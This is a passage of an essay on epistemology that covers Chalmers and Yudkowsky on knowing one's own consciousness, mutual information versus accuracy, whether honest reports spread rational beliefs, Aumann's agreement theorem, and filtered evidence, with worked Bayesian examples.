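Knowledge of one's own experience is a more serious test, since experience is not a matter of pure logic. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers argues that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts. He imagines a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no experiences. The zombie also claims to be conscious, for the same physical reasons as the person, but it is wrong. In 1975, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had argued against views of this kind by assuming a causal theory of knowledge, on which knowing something requires a causal link to it. On that theory, if experience plays no part in causing the judgment "I am conscious", nobody knows that they are conscious.

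Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that experience causes nothing, but denies that the causal theory applies to beliefs about present experience. He argues that any causal link might not have held, so a belief that rests only on such a link could be false even if everything seemed the same. People accept this possibility of error for beliefs about chairs, since they can't rule out being a brain in a vat. He thinks beliefs about present experience are different, because the way things seem already includes the experience. A reliable correlation alone would leave the same possibility of error, though he thinks natural law probably does correlate judgments with experiences.

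In his view, having a red experience justifies the belief that one is having it. He calls this direct relation to the experience "acquaintance." He answers "So what?" to the objection that the same belief would have formed without the experience, because the person would then have lacked evidence that they in fact have.

He later called this discussion "at best suboptimal" and partly replaced it. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) describes someone who attends to a red experience and forms a concept of that very quality. The redness itself supplies the content of the concept, so the experience is part of the belief, a connection he considers "tighter than any causal connection." A zombie has no such experience, so it doesn't share the belief. The account directly covers only this narrow class of beliefs. Most beliefs about experience can be mistaken. For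 example, someone who expects a burn may briefly take a cold sensation for a hot one. Chalmers argues that these fallible beliefs can be justified by inference from the narrow class.

Yudkowsky attacked Chalmers's 1996 account in a post in April 2008. He pointed out that Chalmers's zombie twin writes the same book, so whatever moves the author's fingers would produce the same arguments with or without consciousness. If experience has no physical effects, the book is equally probable either way and has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the state of the blind retina. If the book is nevertheless right about consciousness, that is an unexplained coincidence.

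Yudkowsky also imagined aliens who leave someone a black box. The owner pokes it, gets no reaction, and concludes that it has no effects, forgetting that they can see it. If the aliens had left a second box that really had no effects, the owner would not know it was there. Yudkowsky thinks consciousness is like the first box, because people who turn their attention inward can then say aloud that they are aware.

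Chalmers replied in a comment that Yudkowsky had argued against an easier target, epiphenomenalism, which is the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. Chalmers doesn't hold that view. He holds that zombies are logically possible, but he thinks this still allows consciousness to act on matter, or to be part of matter's inner nature, a view called Russellian monism. He therefore claims only that knowledge doesn't need a causal link to experience, and there may still be one.

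In *Chalmers on the Justification of Phenomenal Judgments* (2001), Tim Bayne argues that Chalmers can't show that acquaintance delivers certainty any better than reliability does. Bayne says acquaintance isn't enough by itself, since an inattentive person has the experience without the certainty, and one can't be certain that the other conditions hold. Chalmers answers that a person can be certain of an experience without being certain of what makes them certain. The coincidence that bothered Yudkowsky has been harder to dismiss. In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz notes that Chalmers himself has raised the problem that the connection between consciousness and what people say about it looks "lucky".

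Yudkowsky and Chalmers are partly arguing about different pieces of evidence. Yudkowsky asks what the words in the book can show. Chalmers agrees that nobody else can be certain he is conscious, but his evidence is his experience, which only he has. Making the experience part of the belief helps explain how the belief could be justified, but it doesn't make the book evidence of experience, because the book would read the same if experience had no effects. The experience is a real exception to the causal requirement only for readers who accept that experience is more than physical functioning. Even for them the exception is small, and Yudkowsky could accommodate it by allowing evidence to be part of a belief as well as a cause of it.

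### Information without accuracy

A commenter on *What is Evidence?* argued that entanglement is necessary for correct beliefs but not sufficient, using the example of an observer who always sees tied laces as untied and untied laces as tied. If the lace is equally likely to be in either state, this observer's belief is always false, yet it has 1 bit of mutual information with the lace, which is the maximum. Mutual information measures how well one state predicts another, whether or not the two match. The eye that is right 90% of the time has 0.53 bits, and so would an eye that was wrong 90% of the time. A friend who knew about the fault could use the bad eye's reports just as well by believing the opposite.

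The inverted belief is therefore good evidence even though it is inaccurate. Yudkowsky writes that "my belief is not entangled with reality" means "my belief is not accurate", which is right except for lucky guesses. But a belief can be entangled with reality and still be inaccurate. Elsewhere in the essay, he excludes such beliefs by assuming that the eyes and brain "work correctly" and by asking for minds that believe snow is white if and only if it is. The inverted observer fails that test, but the test is an addition to the definition, which requires a signal to depend on the facts and doesn't require anyone to read it correctly.

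Alex Flint, an independent researcher, argued in 2021 that mutual information doesn't amount to knowledge either. He imagines a computer in a shipping container that scans its surroundings with a camera, finds a certain object and records its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's memory would have mutual information with the object's location, whatever format it used. But photons from the object also strike the computer's case, where they excite electrons and break chemical bonds, and in time they leave an imprint that depends on where the object was. The case therefore also has high mutual information with the location, though few people would say that it knows where the object is. Flint concludes that information has to be useful and accessible to count as knowledge.

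His other counterexample is a computer that maps its own circuits with an electron microscope. The computer seems to be learning about itself, but its mutual information with itself is just its entropy, which the mapping needn't change. A reader suggested instead measuring how much one part of the computer, such as its memory, comes to reflect the whole, which seems to deal with the problem.

Readers had two main replies about the case. One was that its imprint shows up only under extremely precise measurement. Someone using ordinary instruments would find nothing on the case, but the record in the computer's memory could be read with much less precision. The other was that the imprint is noisy, because light from everything else in the container also strikes the case and nobody knows exactly what state its surface started in.

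The reader who made this second reply compared it to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key. The coded text depends on the message but carries no information about it for someone who knows nothing about the key. The two cards work the same way, with the unseen left card as the key. An observer who knew all about the other light could work out the object's location from the case, much as one can read a photograph because film starts out blank.

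The clause about current uncertainty in *What is Evidence?* already allows for this. The case carries almost no usable information about the object for an ordinary inquirer, but a lot for one who knows the background in perfect detail. Besides, Flint's example is a bigger problem for a definition of knowledge than for a definition of evidence. A fingerprint on a doorknob is evidence before anyone dusts for it, but having the print on it doesn't give the doorknob knowledge of who touched it.

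A record can be inaccessible even to someone who knows the background. One participant in the discussion mentioned a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a file but practically impossible to turn back into it. The hash of a long video depends on every frame, so it has mutual information with the scene, but someone who had only the hash couldn't work out what the camera recorded, even if they knew exactly how the computer had produced it. Someone who already had a copy of the video could use the same hash to confirm that it was genuine. Shannon's measure doesn't capture this difference because it ignores how much computation is needed. For the same reason, it assigns zero uncertainty to the product of two known numbers.

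## Whether rational beliefs should spread between honest people

A belief is contagious, in Yudkowsky's sense, if it gives honest people who trust the speaker a reason to adopt it too. His argument that rational beliefs are contagious, and that people should give up beliefs that aren't, has four steps:

1. My belief is entangled with the fact.
2. My honest report is entangled with my belief.
3. My report is therefore evidence of the fact for you.
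4. If I expect my report to be no evidence for you, I should therefore give up the belief.

### Where the argument can fail

Yudkowsky is discussing only rational beliefs, so he can assume that the belief is linked to the fact. The link between the belief and a report of it depends on language as well as honesty. In the comments on *What is Evidence?*, a newcomer objected that "snow is white" passes easily between people because they mean the same things by "snow" and "white", whereas they often mean different things by abstract words. Another reader replied that a meaningful abstraction must connect with sensory experience somewhere, so two people can in principle work out what the other means. The same reader granted that smells and the experiences of advanced meditators are very hard to describe to someone who hasn't had them.

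If belief and report are both yes-or-no matters, some entanglement always reaches the listener, because the correlations along a chain multiply and the product of nonzero numbers is never zero. The eye that is right 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8 with the lace, and the friend who mishears one report in ten has the same correlation with the speaker. The product is 0.64, which matches the 82% reliability of the whole chain. After ten such links, the last listener is right only 55% of the time. With more than two possible states, the entanglement can be lost completely. Someone who knows that a lace is red and untied may mention only that it is red, and a listener then learns nothing about the knot.

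A report that is entangled with a fact may still not be evidence for a listener who already knows the fact or distrusts the speaker. Yudkowsky's condition covers doubts about the speaker's honesty, but one commenter argued that the listener must also believe that the speaker is rational. If somebody announced that the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody god, was dictating their words, listeners would think they were insane or lying. Even if this person really could recognize messages from the Monster, so that their belief was entangled with reality, nobody else would have much reason to share it. The commenter is right, and the objection affects Yudkowsky's last step. If I expect my report not to convince you, the reason may be your doubts about me rather than a fault in my belief.

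### Private impressions with a good record

A commenter who signed as g, and later as gjm, gave a more difficult case, in which someone occasionally has a strong impression that God is speaking to them, along with a mysterious smell of apricots. They have checked several of the beliefs they acquired this way, and all were surprising and true. They have good reason to trust the next one, but the best they can do to persuade anyone else may be to say that they believe it. Even if they announced each impression at once and asked a friend to check it, the friend might find it hard to rule out a hoax. Gjm agreed that beliefs with incommunicable grounds are suspicious, but thought the main problem with most religious beliefs of this kind is that they haven't been repeatedly tested like this, not that they are private.

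Another reader replied that the person can also report their track record, which gives listeners evidence as good as the person's own, to the extent that they trust the person. Gjm answered that this makes the evidence communicable only in the sense that all evidence is. The other reader thought Yudkowsky meant that sense, since a listener usually takes the speaker's word about a shoelace too.

Some invented numbers show how much the listener's doubts matter. Suppose that the speaker's impressions on yes-or-no questions are right 99% of the time. The listener thinks there is a 5% chance of this and a 95% chance that the impressions are no better than coin flips. The speaker then reports an impression that some claim is true:

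P(report | claim true) = 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.5245  
P(report | claim false) = 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.4755

The likelihood ratio is about 1.1 to 1 for the listener and 99 to 1 for the speaker, who knows how reliable the impressions are. If both started at 50%, the speaker is now 99% sure of the claim and the listener 52%.

A listener who watched ten impressions in a row come true would become 98% confident that they were reliable, and the next one would be worth about 49 to 1 as evidence. Ten successes are less convincing to a listener who only hears of them. If one in ten people with worthless impressions would tell the same story, because they were lying or had forgotten their failures, the story can multiply the listener's odds by 10 at most. The listener's confidence then rises from 5% to no more than 34%, and the next report is worth about 2 to 1.

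The speaker's belief is therefore contagious, but only weakly. Yudkowsky's claim holds if he means that a belief entangled with reality should be at least some evidence for others. Gjm had allowed for that reading, but doubted that anyone thinks their beliefs are no evidence for other people. On that reading, the advice to stop believing applies to few people. It would apply to someone who thought that even a listener who trusted them completely, and knew exactly how they had formed the belief, would have no reason to believe it too.

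Failing to persuade real people shows much less. One commenter pointed out that Galileo wasn't wrong just because he couldn't convince the Church. Another asked whether LessWrong's members should worry that their methods are usually lost on Scientologists. A third replied that Scientologists reject any method that their founder, L. Ron Hubbard, didn't invent or use, so failing to convince them isn't a sign that a method is bad. An audience that would reject a claim whether or not it was true is like the blind retina, and its rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1.

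False beliefs also spread among honest people, and one reader compared contagion to the machine that beeps for every lottery number. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by saying that he treats a failure to spread as strong evidence against a belief, but doesn't treat spreading as strong evidence for it. The strengths can differ, but if failing to spread is evidence against a belief, spreading must be at least weak evidence for it. Suppose 95% of true beliefs and 80% of false ones spread. Spreading then favors truth by only 1.2 to 1, while failing to spread favors falsehood by 4 to 1. These figures are invented too, and where false beliefs are more exciting than true ones, spreading could favor falsehood and failing to spread could favor truth.

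### Aumann's agreement theorem

Yudkowsky's argument gives a listener a reason to move toward the speaker's view, but doesn't establish how far. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a much stronger result in 1976. If two people start with the same prior, update by Bayes' theorem on what each has learned, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors for some claim, those posteriors must be equal. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that common knowledge requires both people to know the two posteriors, to know that the other knows them, to know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

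*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) credits Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with showing in 1982 that two such people will agree after a finite number of rounds of exchanging their current estimates, as long as the number of possible states of the world is finite.

For example, Alice and Bob each start out 50% confident that the shoelace is untied. They look at it separately, and each sees correctly 90% of the time. It looks untied to Alice, so she announces 90%. If it also looked untied to Bob, he combines the two observations and announces 98.8%. Alice can tell from this what he saw, so she moves to 98.8% too. If it looked tied to Bob, the two observations cancel out and both end at 50%. In the first case both end up more confident than either was alone, so they aren't reaching agreement by averaging their beliefs.

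From Alice's point of view, there is an 82% chance that Bob will announce 98.8% and an 18% chance that he will announce 50%. The average is 90%, her own estimate. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) uses a general result of this kind, due to the economist Robin Hanson, to show how far people are from meeting the theorem's conditions. In its example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they satisfy the conditions, Alice should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, whereas one might expect him to move only to 10 or 15% out of respect for her judgment.

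Those conditions are much more demanding than Yudkowsky's, which are that people are honest and believe each other to be honest. Alice and Bob need the same prior, and each must understand how the other's estimate depends on what the other might have seen. Otherwise, neither could work out what to infer from the other's estimate.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example that amounts to two private coin flips. Alice and Bob each know only how their own coin landed, and want to know whether the two coins landed differently. Each gives this a probability of 50%, so they agree from the start, and telling each other "50%" teaches them nothing. If they showed each other the coins, they would know the answer for certain. People who share only their beliefs can therefore miss information they would get from sharing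 their evidence.

### Lasting disagreement

Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, argued in January 2026 that most lasting disagreements show that somebody isn't seeking the truth. He compares listening to an honest report to reading a barometer, which people believe because its reading is entangled with the answer, not as a favor to the barometer. His main example is two people at a stop where a bus comes every half hour. One has no idea when the next bus is due, and the other has just read on the timetable that it will come in six minutes. The first person adopts the second's belief as soon as they hear it. If each had read a different timetable, one giving six minutes and the other twenty, both would conclude that one timetable was out of date and give most of their probability to those two times. Neither would favor their own timetable just because they had read it.

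Most disagreements that people care about aren't like this. They last, and people can predict that they will, whereas Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way their own beliefs will move. Davis infers that at least one party is behaving as if they had some goal other than the truth. In his view, bias can cause this without anyone consciously lying.

He also warns against treating such disagreements as conflicts that people can settle by being more cooperative. In his example, Jade sees 20% of things that aren't green as green, and Ruby sees 20% of things that aren't red as red. Both look at a series of objects that are all gray. Jade thinks that 20% are green and none are red, and Ruby thinks the reverse. If each tries to see the other's point of view, they may agree that 20% are green and 20% are red, which is further from the truth than either's original view. Davis advises that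 when Ruby calls an object red, Jade should keep to her own view and suggest comparing the object with color samples.

Jade and Ruby are sincere, and each might well think the other is, so this is another case in which Yudkowsky's stated conditions hold and mistaken beliefs spread. Jade could do better by allowing for Ruby's bias than by accepting or ignoring what Ruby says. If Ruby never misses a red object, her calling something red has a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1. If one object in a hundred is red, her report raises the probability that an object is red from 1% to about 5%.

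Readers replied that honest people can disagree for a long time. One said that persistent disagreements among people they respect usually come from evidence and reasoning that the two sides haven't shared, because sharing it would take too long or because some of it is secret. Under Aumann's conditions, people need to exchange only their estimates to reach agreement, so unshared evidence and reasoning can't be the whole explanation. But real people often know too little about each other's evidence to interpret an estimate alone, so they also need the reasons, which take time to share.

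Another reader pointed out that one party may be mistaken about the other. If I wrongly think you are running a scam about bus times, our estimates won't converge, even though we are both honest. Because I distrust you, your announcement doesn't make your real estimate common knowledge, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is a counterexample to Davis's inference, unless he counts every mistaken suspicion as a bias.

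A third reply was that Aumann's theorem has no practical implications for people with limited time to think. Aaronson found that two people need to exchange only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. The messages can be as short as two bits.

Aaronson also gives a procedure by which people with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody could reliably tell the difference. They repeatedly sample possible states of the world and estimate the answer in each. With ε and δ both at 1/2, Alice and Bob need only come within 50 percentage points of each other half the time. Even for that, his bound is at most 16 messages but more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls to the sampling and estimating routines, a number with over 11,000 digits.

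This much computation is hopelessly impractical, but only one procedure is known to need it, and agreement may be possible with less. Aaronson expected that others could improve the bound. He also noted that the procedure needs so much computation because it is designed for people who can't directly imagine situations that fit the conversation so far, which real people probably can to some extent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* still lists it as an open question when two people can agree with a feasible amount of computation.

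After doing the work, Aaronson came to think that the mistake was assuming a common prior. Before, he would have explained lasting disagreement either by limits on communication and computation or by someone's being dishonest, irrational or indifferent to truth. The second explanation is close to Davis's view. Aaronson writes that what five-year-olds are taught at Sunday school partly sets their priors, rather than being evidence on which they update a shared prior over possible religions.

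Aaronson presents a serious argument for the other side, drawn from work by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people's priors differ because of their schools or friends, one can go back to a time before those influences and treat everything since as evidence. If the difference goes all the way back to their genes, it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they would have rejected with different genes. Aaronson answers that understanding someone else's prior is very different from adopting it, though he doesn't think every prior is equally rational. His answer helps explain why people don't converge, but it is weaker as an argument that they shouldn't. Either way, a lasting disagreement can come from different starting points, so it is some evidence of bias but not proof.

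### True reports that mislead

A speaker can mislead by choosing which truths to pass on, even if the listener shares the speaker's prior and correctly believes the speaker is honest. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky discussed the problem in a post a week after *What Is Evidence?*. The paid arguer with the two boxes is an extreme example. Davis developed the idea in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), and posted *Hazards of Selection Effects on Approved Information* on LessWrong in February 2026. Both of Davis's posts link to Yudkowsky's essay.

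In the 2019 post, a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but nobody knows which. Each observed head is 2 to 1 evidence that the coin favors heads. Someone who never lies flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they always report those three flips, however they land, the report is 8 to 1 evidence that the coin favors heads, and the probability of that rises from 50% to 89%. If they instead report every head and nothing else, the same report implies that the other seven flips were tails. It is then 16 to 1 evidence that the coin favors tails, and the probability that it favors heads falls to 6%.

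A listener who knows the speaker's rule for choosing what to report can work out the right answer, but one who is wrong about the rule can be badly misled. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time and someone flips it ten thousand times, there will be about a hundred tails. A speaker who reports only the tails could convince a trusting listener that the coin strongly favors tails.

Uncertainty about the speaker's rule for choosing what to report can make a report almost useless. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to have picked three flips at random beforehand or to be reporting every head. The two interpretations nearly cancel out, so the same three heads raise the probability that the coin favors heads only from 50% to 51%.

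Davis thinks filtering is worse when a whole community does it in the same direction. If only one person is selective, their reports will differ from everyone else's, and listeners can allow for that. He imagines a city in which most people belong to a political faction, the Greens. A third of the facts seem to favor the Greens, a third seem to favor their rivals, the Blues, and a third seem to favor neither. Anyone who reports more than one "blue" fact for every three "green" ones risks losing friends and promotions. Nobody has to lie, but a newcomer who takes the community's reports for a fair sample will get a distorted picture.

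To measure the damage, he takes an issue with nine relevant facts, three of each kind, and scores public discussion by its entropy, which is highest when every fact gets equal attention:

| What people report | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| All nine facts equally | 3.17 |
| No blue facts | 2.58 |
| Each blue fact a third as often as the others | 3.03 |

The last row describes honest residents who stay within the limit. Each can mention only one blue fact, but different people mention different ones, so together they mention all three. Davis warns that he made up the assumptions, and a commenter doubted the scoring, which gives three green facts and three gray ones the same score as two of each color, even though the first set leaves out one side of the issue. The objection is a good one, because the score in the last row is only 4% below the maximum even though green facts get three times as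 much attention as blue ones, which could easily change someone's mind.

In a later review of the post, Davis connected this to the puzzle of lasting disagreement. He suggested that people rarely lie outright, but that their motives affect which questions they ask. Two honest people can therefore report nothing false and still not reach agreement.

His partial remedy is for people to disclose how they choose what to report, if they can do so without being punished in the same way. One commenter did this, saying that he generally avoids national politics online unless a topic is especially important to him or to effective altruism. He recommended describing such rules broadly enough to cover topics that may become sensitive later, because it can be risky to announce that you won't discuss a topic just as it becomes controversial.
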